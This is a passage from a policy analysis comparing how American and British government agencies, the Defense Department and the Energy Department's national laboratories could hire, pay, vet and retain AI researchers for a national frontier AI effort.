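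The maximum total pay has not risen recently. An earlier advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered £145,000 in 2025, including a base salary of £68,770. The base later rose by £2,755, but the allowance fell by the same amount. A senior researcher gained about £800 a year in pension contributions but no extra pay overall, while prices rose.

Even so, the institute has recruited from leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI. Its other technical staff include people from Anthropic. The institute does not give numbers for each company, so it is hard to tell how many of these recruits were senior researchers who had a lot to give up by leaving.

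### Foreign researchers and British vetting

Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or permission to stay in Britain indefinitely. An Indian or Chinese machine-learning engineer could therefore apply there for the kind of work that CAISI reserves for US citizens.

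Every successful applicant goes through a criminal record check and a basic identity and background check. The institute also strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. That check and Security Clearance, the next level up, usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest of the three, usually requires ten years.

These rules limit the open policy in sensitive fields. The chemical and biological post in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* required the ability to pass Developed Vetting, which largely restricted it to UK nationals. The 2025 strategic awareness post required Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting later. A researcher who had just arrived from abroad could work on many of the institute's problems, but probably not on its most secret ones.

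The two countries treat highly classified work fairly similarly, but their rules differ most for other work. Britain decides how much vetting each technical role needs, while the American centre excludes non-citizens whatever they would work on.

### Turnover in Britain

The British institute has also lost senior people. By late 2026 its careers page listed Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. In September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

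The institute does not seem to publish a turnover rate, and one can't be calculated from these changes. The institute also plans for some turnover. In Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, it asked applicants to stay for at least 24 months, about the length of a Tech Force term. If most technical staff left after two years, Britain would have the same trouble keeping its knowledge as an American programme of temporary staff. However, there is no public report of the British government removing an institute leader because of a previous employer.

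### Whether pay explains the difference

The technical allowance does not explain Britain's larger staff very well, because it makes up for a low base salary and brings total pay only to roughly what NIST already offers. At $1.35 to the pound, the top British package is about $196,000, slightly below the top of CAISSI's range. A typical recruit to the mid-2026 research post would start at level 4, on about $115,000 to $128,000, while CAISSI's technical posts started at about $122,000.

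Pay may still be part of the explanation because local job markets differ. The same salary is probably more competitive in London than in San Francisco, where frontier companies set the standard for pay. Britain can also offer it to people of almost any nationality, so each post has more potential applicants. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also recruit in London, and £145,000 is far below what they can pay a leading researcher.

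Budget explains more of the difference in staffing. At the assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, the American centre's regular $10 million would pay for 40 people, while $80 million would pay for 320. Neither body can spend its whole budget on staff, but the American centre could not match Britain's workforce even with unlimited willing applicants.

A higher pay ceiling could even make the American centre smaller, because raising 40 researchers from $197,200 to $400,000 would cost about $8.1 million a year, or four-fifths of its regular allocation. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so it can spend nearly twice as much per employee on salaries, computing power and outside research.

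Political backing has probably helped the British institute as well. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Recruits can reasonably expect someone in government to read their results. The American centre has good researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, but its tests had little influence on the main decisions of 2026.

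Britain has the advantage in stability and freedom to publish. It advertises opportunities to publish and to collaborate outside government, and Stern's study of biologists found that they accepted lower salaries for similar freedom. The American centre took away much of this stability and freedom without raising pay. That could make recruitment harder, though the effect is impossible to measure because all its teams have stopped hiring. Britain listed no open technical roles in late 2026 either, so a hiring freeze alone is weak evidence of decline.

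The two institutes' results are also hard to compare. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that Britain's money and staff have made a practical difference. But CAISI may have reported some findings privately, particularly if they involved classified information.

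The evidence suggests that pay near the federal cap can attract a small, capable group and that the American centre's size depends mainly on its budget. It doesn't show that such pay would attract the hundreds of researchers needed for a project to train frontier models. Testing jobs let researchers work with systems from several companies at once, an attraction that other jobs may not offer.

### What a civilian lead could offer

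A civilian lead agency can employ many people before they have a clearance, and some who never get one. The Frontier Assessment post shows that this already works for American citizens. Britain can choose from a wider range of researchers because of its nationality rule, and making the US lead agency civilian would not by itself change the American rules. To hire as widely, the agency would need a change in the federal rules or a contractor that could hire non-citizens for unclassified work.

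The centre is also exposed to political decisions. No statute sets out its current responsibilities, its budget is small, and many of its staff have no long-term job security. Within eight months, the administration could replace its leader, limit its publications and change whom it reports to. The president can also replace the heads of defence and intelligence agencies, but those agencies have legal duties and thousands of career staff who continue the work. A large civilian AI agency might become just as durable, but it would be most vulnerable in its first few years.

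Congress could reduce that risk by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026. The bill would give the centre a basis in law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety testing.

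A law that only named the centre and listed its tasks would not stop a commerce secretary from removing another director after four days. The law would also need to limit the grounds for removal, if the courts allowed that, or at least require the secretary to give Congress written reasons. The White House could also help candidates from industry by settling any objection to where they have worked before they resign.

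### The case for working closely with the White House

There is a good argument for moving the centre's staff closer to the president. In June 2026 the administration blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer found that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had fought over it. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but the results had little effect. Direct access to the White House might have brought the results into the discussion sooner.

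Britain's experience supports this argument. Its institute advertises direct access to the prime minister's office as a reason to join, and that access does not seem to have stopped it from publishing. Ambitious researchers may well prefer a place where they can influence decisions to an independent one that is ignored.

Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change. The administration could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by putting the arrangement in writing, letting the centre's scientists sign their own conclusions, and publishing whatever is safe to release. Staff would also need protection when their conclusions were unwelcome.

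Closer ties could also bring the centre more money, because a White House that relied on its tests would have a reason to request a larger budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. One draft bill would authorise $100 million, more than the British institute receives. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million, because House rules barred members from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected $20 million to fund only slightly more of the centre's present work. In November 2026, after the informal reporting had begun, the centre's yearly allocation was still $10 million.

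## The Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, has personnel powers that the Commerce Department's testing centre lacks. Five of its offices have up to 250 posts between them for specialists, each of whom can be paid more than the president. The department can also hire scientists without advertising the job, and borrow engineers from a company that keeps paying them. But Congress granted these powers one at a time, for particular offices and purposes, and few of them fit a project to train frontier models. The office that runs the department's AI programmes has none of the 250 posts.

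### Expert posts at DARPA and ten other offices

The best-paid posts come from section 4092 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Personnel management authority to attract experts*. It lets the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, appoint up to 140 people outside the civil service hiring rules. Appointments last up to four years, and the agency can extend them by two more. The section has also given smaller numbers of posts to ten other offices.

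DARPA can pay these staff up to 150% of the vice president's annual compensation. So can four of the other offices:

- the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military (35 posts)
- the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies that matter to defence (30)
- the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites (25)
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons (20)

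The Federal Register's *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025) lists the vice president's official salary for 2026 as $292,300, which puts the ceiling at $438,450. The ceiling could be lower in practice, because the law refers to the compensation "payable" to the vice president, and Congress had frozen that payable rate until at least 30 January 2026, according to OPM's *Rates of Basic Pay for Members of the Senior Executive Service (SES)*.

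The head of each office sets the salary without applying to OPM, so this power is much quicker to use than critical position pay. A researcher paid $438,450 would still earn only about a quarter of the average OpenAI package, or 55% of the lower estimate, which counts only a third of the stock.

Salaries this high became possible in December 2024. Before then, only ten of the posts, five at DARPA and five at the Space Development Agency, could pay more than the vice president's salary. The department does not appear to publish how many of the 250 posts it has filled or what their holders earn, so it is unclear whether anyone receives close to the maximum.

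Another five offices share 77 posts, most of which can pay no more than the senior-level maximum of $228,000. The military laboratories have 40 of them. The research undersecretary's office, the weapons testing office and Cyber Command have ten each, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has seven.

The eleventh allotment gave five posts to the official in charge of the department's AI work. That power lapsed on 31 December 2024, eight days after Congress created the 30 posts for finance experts at the Office of Strategic Capital.

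### Outside experts, loans from companies and the laboratories

A separate law lets the department employ up to 2,500 Highly Qualified Experts at a time. According to the U.S. Code, they must come from outside the civil service and the armed forces, and they can serve for up to five years, with a possible one-year extension. Their salaries follow the senior-level scale, and their total annual pay, including bonuses, may not exceed the vice president's salary. The program has enough posts for the 1,000-person project in the earlier example, but it pays little more than the best ordinary federal offer.

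The department's original policy was also stricter than the law. It barred these experts from doing the work of regular employees or filling in during staff shortages, according to FEDweek's *DOD to Begin New Hiring Program*. The statute contains no such ban, so the department could write a looser policy for an AI project. The number of current experts would be a poor measure of technical recruitment, because Congress also requires the department to use this route for its "senior mentors", the retired generals and officials who advise on war games and exercises.

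The public-private talent exchange gives the Defense Department a way to borrow employees from companies that other agencies lack. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not cover companies, and Congress designed the exchange to complement it, according to the America First Policy Institute. A company's employee can work at the department for three months to two years, extendable to four years in total, while the company continues to pay them. A frontier researcher could therefore serve with little or no loss of income. But the company has to do without a valuable employee while paying their salary, and the conflict-of-interest rules still apply.

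Unlike DARPA, the defense laboratories employ scientists to do their own research. About 20 of them, including the Naval Research Laboratory, run their own personnel systems, which generally replace General Schedule grades with broad pay bands. Their directors can appoint scientists and engineers directly and can move student employees into permanent jobs without competition. Most staff still earn no more than about the General Schedule cap.

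The laboratories can pay a few people much more. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced Pay Authority for Certain Research and Technology Positions* lets the Army, Navy and Air Force departments each pay five laboratory specialists up to $379,650 with the approval of the service's acquisition chief. They can pay more, with no legal upper limit, if the service secretary approves. This is the only one of the Defense Department's own pay scales that could legally match a private-sector package, but it covers only 15 people, for less than five years each.

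| Power | Posts | Highest salary in 2026 | Term | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4092, five best-paid offices | 250 | $438,450 | 4 years, plus 2 at most offices | DARPA programme managers and other specialists; no public count |
| Section 4092, five other offices | 77 | $228,000 for most | 4 years, plus 2 at most offices | no public count |
| Highly Qualified Experts | 2,500 | about $228,000, before any locality pay | 5 years, plus 1 | outside specialists and retired officers |
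| Laboratories' top-pay posts | 15 | $379,650, or more with a secretary's approval | under 5 years | no public count |
| Laboratories' ordinary systems | no single limit | about $197,200 for most staff | permanent or temporary | most laboratory scientists and engineers |
| Cyber Excepted Service | no limit in the law | about $197,200 | permanent or temporary | 3,000 to 5,000 posts planned in the first two phases |
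| Public-private talent exchange | no fixed number | the company's own salary | 3 months to 2 years, up to 4 in total | no public count |

The department can also employ foreigners more freely than most agencies. Its yearly spending acts exempt its personnel from the general ban on paying non-citizens, and the presidential order on citizenship covers only the competitive service. It could in principle hire an Indian or British researcher into an excepted post for unclassified work. But much of the department's research is classified, and that researcher could not work on it except under the narrow limited-access exception.

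### The Cyber Excepted Service

The Cyber Excepted Service is a separate hiring and pay system for civilian cyber staff. Congress authorised it in 2015 for people who carry out or support US Cyber Command's work. A defence act for fiscal 2026 extended it to critical roles in other commands and agencies that support Cyber Command, according to the Department of War's *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System*. An AI team that built tools for cyber operations would qualify, but a team training a general model probably would not.

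Its main strength is speed. Managers can appoint a candidate on the spot when ordinary methods are unlikely to find anyone. In 2024 the department filled about half of its new positions in the system by direct hire and took an average of 73 days to hire a cyber worker, according to Federal News Network's *Upswing in direct hire helps DoD fill cyber workforce gaps*. The government-wide average the year before was 101 days.

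Other parts of the department can now hire in much the same way. A broad direct-hire authority, which began in December 2025 and runs until September 2030, covers science, engineering and cyber jobs in the competitive service. Managers need not give public notice or apply veterans' preference, according to the Department of War's *Comparison between DHA for DoW and CES* (2026). Tech Force would have benefited from the exemption from veterans' preference.

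Higher pay in the cyber system mostly helps junior and mid-level staff. The U.S. Code ties salaries to those of comparable jobs elsewhere in the department and applies the same maximums. The system adds two steps to each grade and lets the department pay a supplement for scarce skills. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Excepted Service Targeted Local Market Supplement*, an older pay table, shows a 57% supplement that raised everyone at the top grade to the legal cap of $191,900, so more experience did not increase a senior specialist's pay.

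Staff have reasons to stay out of the system. New recruits serve three years on probation, compared with one year in most competitive-service jobs. Existing employees can refuse to transfer, and some do because they worry about their career prospects or don't understand the pay rules, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent* (2026). Some employees who join have to apply as outsiders to return to the competitive service, and those serving overseas can lose their guaranteed right to return to their old jobs.

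In April 2026 the department asked Congress to fix these problems and cut probation to two years. It was still short about 20,000 cyber professionals, down from an estimated 28,000 in 2024. The drop may reflect abolished posts as well as hiring. The administration sought to cut 5% to 8% of the department's civilian staff, and the Defense Information Systems Agency, an important user of the cyber system, lost about a tenth of its personnel, MeriTalk reported.

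### How DARPA gets research done

DARPA has about 220 government employees, roughly 100 of them programme managers, and no laboratories of its own. A manager usually arrives from a university, a company or the military with an idea for a research programme and leaves within three to five years. If the agency's leaders approve the idea, the manager invites proposals, funds several outside teams, tests their progress at fixed points and stops paying those that fall behind.

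DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced a useful result without DARPA employing the people who wrote the code. The agency launched the competition in 2023 to find out whether AI systems could discover and repair flaws in widely used software. DARPA set the task, rules and prizes, and the contestants built the systems. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the contestants access to models they had already trained. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and the winner received $4 million.

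Short terms suit this kind of work because new managers bring recent knowledge and have little reason to protect a failing programme they did not start. DARPA can also tolerate many failures, because a success such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, outweighs them.

DARPA's record is evidence that it can choose and judge research, but running a frontier laboratory takes different skills. Several hundred people have to work on the same code, data and computing cluster, often for years. Engineers keep a training run going through hardware failures at night, researchers remember which earlier experiments went wrong, and security staff protect the finished weights. Because these jobs depend on one another, an agency cannot easily divide them among rival contractors and then drop the weakest. DARPA's record is therefore little evidence of whether the Defense Department could run a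 laboratory.

DARPA also has too few posts. Its 140 are fewer than half the number needed for the 300 senior researchers in the earlier example, and it already needs many of them for programme managers. Even if Congress added enough posts, four-year terms would mean replacing about 75 of the 300 researchers every year. A contractor could employ the researchers instead, as at the Energy Department's laboratories, but DARPA would then need permanent staff who could supervise one very large institution.

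If companies did the training and the government only directed them, DARPA would be a much stronger candidate. It could set technical goals, compare results and hire managers from the companies at competitive federal salaries. It would still have to adjust to a project with few rival teams to compare, in which one failure might cost billions of dollars.

### The AI office's staffing

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened in 2022, combining several data and AI teams. It lost many senior and technical people in 2025. Politico reported that nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a small group of technologists inside the office, resigned that spring. The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering.

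Cameron Stanley became head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in January 2026, after his predecessor had stayed less than a year. On 13 November the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump had ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The renaming did not change the office's programmes.

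Its website now lists only two leaders, Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that an anonymous source said several other senior posts were unfilled and Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System. Palantir built Maven, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was in charge of it. The evidence for the vacancies is thin because it comes from one unnamed source, but the department's silence makes them hard to rule out.

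Leadership has also changed at the Defense Innovation Unit, one of the five best-paid offices. Vincent (2026) reports in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* that the unit's head, Owen West, took a leave of absence in October to help set up the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and that Travis Metz replaced him.

Even with every post filled, the AI office would be a weak base for a frontier laboratory. Its main job is to give military users AI tools, and companies train the models that most of those tools use. The office could probably supply users, data and clear requirements to a national project. To hire researchers, it would have to use the undersecretary's ten expert posts, the Highly Qualified Experts route or a new law.

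### Finding the AI staff it already has

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Defense Department could not identify its AI workforce. Federal occupation codes have no category for AI work, so personnel records may not distinguish a data scientist who trains models from one who prepares budget charts. The department had defined some AI work roles but had not decided who would label the matching jobs in its personnel systems, or when. Without those labels, a lead agency could not tell which AI workers it could reassign from its own staff and which it would have to recruit.

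The services have made some progress since. The Army has created a speciality for AI and machine-learning officers, called 49B, and the Navy created a robotics speciality for enlisted sailors in 2024. But each service is building its own career track, and the department still has no full data on which AI staff leave or why, according to *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is an advocacy group that wants a special pay system for national security AI staff, so it has an interest in stressing the gaps, but its account fits GAO's closely.

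In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department ordered the military services to use their special hiring and pay powers and to develop new talent programmes. ARI found that none of those programmes was public by about May. Under the strategy, the department was also to use Tech Force to speed up hiring. Tech Force's defence branch, War Force, is probably the clearest result so far.

Congress has considered going further with two hiring pilots in a House subcommittee's draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. One would bring Tech Force members into the department and select them through skills tests. The other would recruit people quickly in critical technologies, with AI listed first. Both appeared in section-by-section form in mid-2026, according to ARI's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* Neither appears to have become law by early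 December.

Even if enacted, the pilots would expire, and the first could be no larger than the number of recruits Tech Force can supply. Two other draft provisions would require the department's civilian buyers to prove they understand AI, and completing a course would not be enough. These requirements could matter more than the pilots while the department buys most of its AI from companies.

### Technology executives in uniform

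The armed forces can also make a civilian expert an officer without years of service in lower ranks. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four people from the technology industry lieutenant colonels and placed them in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. All four kept their civilian careers.

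The Army expected about 120 hours of service a year from each of the four, or about 480 hours in total, which is less than a quarter of one full-time job. In that time they can advise a general on what to buy or whom to recruit, but they can't run a research team.

The commissions avoid the pay problem because the officers live on their private income. But full-time basic pay in 2026 is at most about $149,000 a year for a lieutenant colonel and $184,900 for a colonel, although officers also receive untaxed housing allowances.

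Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all sell or offer technology to the military, and Palantir, Sankar's company, built Maven. The Army said the officers would not work on matters involving their own employers. That rule addresses conflicts over individual contracts, but an executive who helps shape the Army's general view of AI may still benefit the whole industry.

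### Whether researchers would work for the military

Some AI researchers object to military work on principle. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, the programme that grew into the present system. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The signers were a small part of Google's workforce, but a national project may depend on a few particular people, and some of them could share the objection.

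The industry has since moved closer to the military. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI, Meta and others have taken defence work. The military mission would strongly attract some recruits. But a safety researcher who fears that the resulting model will choose targets would still be harder to recruit than one who expects to defend hospitals from cyberattacks. A civilian lead agency could employ both, while the Defense Department might lose the first researcher before discussing salary.

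### Rotation, rank and command

Military staff would bring useful experience to an AI project. Many officers already have clearances, and they know how a commander would use a model and what could go wrong in the field. They are also used to night shifts, strict access rules and written procedures, which a large computing centre needs. If a model behaved dangerously during training, a clear chain of command could help someone stop the run quickly.

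Rotation is the most obvious drawback. Officers typically change jobs every two or three years to gain the broad experience promotion boards expect. An officer who needed six months to learn the project and stayed for 30 would spend a fifth of the posting learning. The department could let specialists stay longer, but this may hurt their chances of promotion. A 2021 study that ARI cites recorded complaints that Navy personnel who developed AI skills became "unpromotable". The evidence is anecdotal, but the complaints are plausible because promotion boards reward more traditional careers.

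Rank can also distort research. A captain who finds an error in a colonel's test may hesitate to say so, particularly if the colonel writes the captain's performance report. Good officers invite disagreement before they decide, and military whistleblower law protects some reports of danger, but a junior researcher may still keep quiet about a doubtful result that isn't yet clearly dangerous.

Research on mountaineering gives a rough idea of the trade-off in hierarchy. *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams* (2015), by Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky, examined more than 5,000 Himalayan expeditions. Teams from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit but also had more deaths. The paper suggests that hierarchy improves coordination but discourages people from sharing warnings. National culture is a crude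 proxy for rank, and climbing differs from laboratory work, so the study is much better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

The department could limit the damage by deciding which jobs require a military officer. Officers could handle physical security, operations and contact with military users, while civilian scientists chose the experiments and reviewed one another's work. Long-term civilians could also preserve the project's knowledge as officers came and went. For this to work, the commander would have to let a civilian scientist delay a test or a release, even when a general wanted the model sooner.

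## The Energy Department's laboratories

Universities, companies and non-profit organisations run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under contract and employ the staff. Most scientists at the department's laboratories are therefore not federal employees, unlike civilian scientists at military laboratories. A physicist at Los Alamos works on a government site, often with classified information, but the General Schedule does not set the physicist's pay and OPM has no say in the hiring.

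### How the contract works

The government owns the laboratory's land, buildings and equipment, decides what the laboratory should work on and provides the budget. Under a management and operating (M&O) contract, an outside organisation appoints the director, hires the staff and does the work. The contractor at Los Alamos is Triad, formed by the research non-profit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The University of Tennessee and Battelle jointly run Oak Ridge, and a company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne.

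These laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), privately run bodies that do long-term research for the government. An FFRDC gets unusual access to government data and facilities. In return, it must work in the public interest and may not use that access to compete with private companies.

The model dates from the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer first planned to make the Los Alamos scientists Army officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, objected that military discipline would damage the research. In 1943 the Army hired the University of California to employ the scientists and buy their supplies, but kept control of the site and its security. The university ran Los Alamos alone until 2006. That year, after a series of safety and security failures, the department gave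 the contract to a consortium that included the university.

Today the contractor designs a pay system, and the department's contracting officer approves it at the start. The contractor then pays its staff and the government reimburses the cost. Auditors review the spending every year and can refuse to cover pay they find unreasonable. Under the Department of Energy's August order, *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026), officials also approve the pay of the laboratory's top official and other key personnel named in the contract, but not each scientist's salary.

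The contractor recovers its costs and can also earn a fee, nearly all of which depends on performance. The Department of Energy's *Subpart 970.15—Contracting by Negotiation* (2024) sets the maximum fee on a sliding scale. For research costing $500 million a year, the maximum starts at about $7.2 million and rises by half a cent for each additional dollar of cost. Officials then adjust the result for the difficulty of the work and other circumstances. With the adjustments in the department's worked example for research, a laboratory with $1 billion of eligible costs could earn at most $12.3 million, or 1.2% of those costs. Buildings and some large equipment purchases don't count toward the fee, so a contractor would gain little by buying more AI chips than it needed.

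The department can cut a contractor's fee and shorten its contract after a failure in safety or in protecting classified information. The contractor at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, starts with five years and can earn up to 15 more through good annual ratings. After a serious failure, the department can take away up to three of the earned years, according to the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025). For a university or company, losing three years of running a laboratory is probably a bigger threat than losing part of a 1.2% fee.

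When the contract to run a laboratory passes to a new contractor, most of the staff stay. Fermilab's present contractor took control on 1 January 2025, three months after winning the contract. A new contractor at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York would have to take over the pension plans and credit employees with their past service and unused leave. Anyone it offered a job would get no severance pay. The director and a few senior managers may leave, but researchers may notice little change beyond the name of their employer.

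A 2026 executive order favouring fixed-price contracts has created new uncertainty about the reimbursement model. A law firm quoted in the Exchange Monitor (2026) expects the order to significantly affect how contractors bid and set prices. Fixed prices would suit frontier research badly because nobody can predict how many experiments will fail.

### The cap on contractor pay

Congress limits how much the government will reimburse for any one contractor employee's compensation. Shire and Buchanan (2026), consultants to government contractors, calculated a 2026 limit of $695,000 in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*. The official limit for 2025 was $671,000, according to the Defense Contract Audit Agency's *Audit Alert on Contractor Compensation Cap*. The cap covers bonuses, deferred pay and some benefits as well as salary, so comparing it with the federal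 salaries in the table slightly overstates how much more the laboratories can pay.

| Pay level in 2026 | Amount | Contractor cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GS cap | $197,200 | 3.5 |
| EX-I | $253,100 | 2.7 |
| DARPA's best-paid expert posts | $438,450 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI package, lower estimate | $792,000 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI package, average | $1.79 million | 0.4 |

A contractor can pay more than the cap out of its own money, and an agency head can approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. But the contractor's own money is limited. If the contractor in the earlier example spent its whole $12.3 million fee on 300 senior researchers, each would get an extra $41,000.

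Hardly any laboratory scientist is likely to earn close to $695,000, because other limits apply first. Brookhaven's contract, for instance, limits everyone else's pay, including bonuses, to the base salary that the government reimburses for the director. If that salary were $500,000, the laboratory could not recover the cost of paying an AI researcher $600,000 without the contracting officer's permission.

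For most staff, the pay plan is the tighter limit. Under the Department of Energy's *Advance Understandings on Human Resources*, Berkeley Lab in California aimed to match market salaries on average, as measured by pay surveys. Each year the laboratory asked the department to approve a total for raises. It could spend up to 1% of its payroll on promotions and adjustments, and 0.2% on performance awards, before it had to ask for more.

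Suppose a laboratory with a $600 million payroll wanted to raise the salaries of 300 researchers from $200,000 to $400,000. The raises would cost $60 million, ten times its $6 million promotion fund, even though the new salaries would be far below the legal cap. The laboratory could request the money separately, but it would have to explain why one group needed so much. It could also use signing and retention bonuses, which the Berkeley terms allowed for people with critical skills.

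Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne do not seem to publish what their AI staff earn as a group. California law requires Livermore to state pay ranges in its job adverts, and in recent years those for experienced machine-learning staff have mostly been roughly $145,000 to $225,000, a fifth to a third of the cap. The top of that range is somewhat higher than the top of the General Schedule, but the pay is closer to what CAISI advertises than to what a frontier company pays in salary alone.

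### Looser pay rules since 2025

The department has since given up some of its control. In *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright told officials to remove pay requirements from laboratory contracts unless they were required by law or helped track pension liabilities. Until then, laboratories needed yearly reviews of their spending plans for raises, bonuses, relocation and retention, and the department's approval for any changes, according to *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs* (Zhang, 2025).

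The change has probably done more to speed up hiring than to raise pay. Kimberly Sawyer, who directs the Jefferson Lab in Virginia, expected it to cut the time it takes to hire key personnel by up to 40%. John Wagner, who chairs the council of laboratory directors, told Zhang that the directors did not intend to make "dramatic differences" in pay.

In August 2026, the department also revised or cancelled about 58 of its directives. Berkeley's contract included 34 of them, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Cancelling a directive does not by itself change existing contracts, so a laboratory must follow the old requirement until the department amends its contract.

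A laboratory could now probably pay its 300 senior researchers $400,000 each without asking OPM or using any of the government's 800 critical pay posts. It would need the money, a director whose reimbursed salary was at least as high, and evidence of market pay that would satisfy the auditors. A $400,000 salary would look extravagant compared with those in surveys of universities and other laboratories, but ordinary compared with those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's visa filings.

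Federal pay politics can still affect contractor staff, even though they are not federal employees. In December 2010 the Department of Energy (2010) froze the merit raises it reimbursed for them. An AI laboratory could face a similar freeze in a year when Congress or the president wanted to show restraint.

### Q and L clearances

The Energy Department grants its own clearances because the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons information separately from other secrets. The act calls this information Restricted Data, and it is classified from the moment someone produces it. A Q clearance is equivalent to Top Secret and gives access to Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance is roughly equivalent to Secret and gives much less access.

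Not everyone on a frontier AI project would need a Q clearance. Model weights and training methods are not Restricted Data, so the government could protect them under the ordinary classification system. Researchers who trained a model on weapons data, or tested how much information about bomb design it could produce, would need a Q clearance.

Whether the department would clear AI staff faster than DCSA does is uncertain. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* reported that decisions became modestly faster in early fiscal 2025. Top Secret cases still took longer than Secret ones, and reinvestigations took longest, but the report didn't give the number of days. The department controls the final decision, so it could decide AI recruits' cases first, but it usually relies on DCSA for the investigation.

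Laboratory staff have some financial protection if their clearance is questioned. At Berkeley Lab, an employee whose access the department suspends can move to unclassified work at the same base salary. If no such job is available, the laboratory can put the employee on paid leave until the department decides the case. This would reassure a researcher with relatives abroad, who has more reason than most to worry about a clearance review.

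### Foreign researchers on open work

Contractors employ the laboratories' staff, so the laboratories can hire non-citizens for unclassified research. Before a foreign researcher starts, the laboratory must check which buildings, computers and information the person will use and whether export rules apply. Citizens of countries that the department considers sensitive get a closer review.

The Senate Intelligence Committee counted about 40,000 foreigners who had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Most were probably visitors and outside users of scientific equipment, so the figure is little help in estimating how many the laboratories employ.

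Since April 2025, a defence law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver. The Department of Energy (2026) also lists a provision on admission to weapons plants among the conditions of its 2026 funding. Some senators want a similar ban at all 17 of the department's laboratories.

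Counterintelligence rules have become stricter too. In February 2026 the department replaced its 1992 intelligence order with a much broader one. The new order covers insider threats and access by foreign nationals and requires counterintelligence terms in contracts, according to GovWin's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026).

For an AI effort, the choice between laboratories could therefore matter almost as much as the choice of department. Argonne or Oak Ridge could still hire a Chinese machine-learning researcher for open work, but Los Alamos and Livermore ordinarily could not. Choosing either of those two could rule out many of the Chinese-educated researchers whom MacroPolo counted at US institutions. The open laboratories would also suit recruits who object to weapons work.

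### Staffing the Genesis Mission

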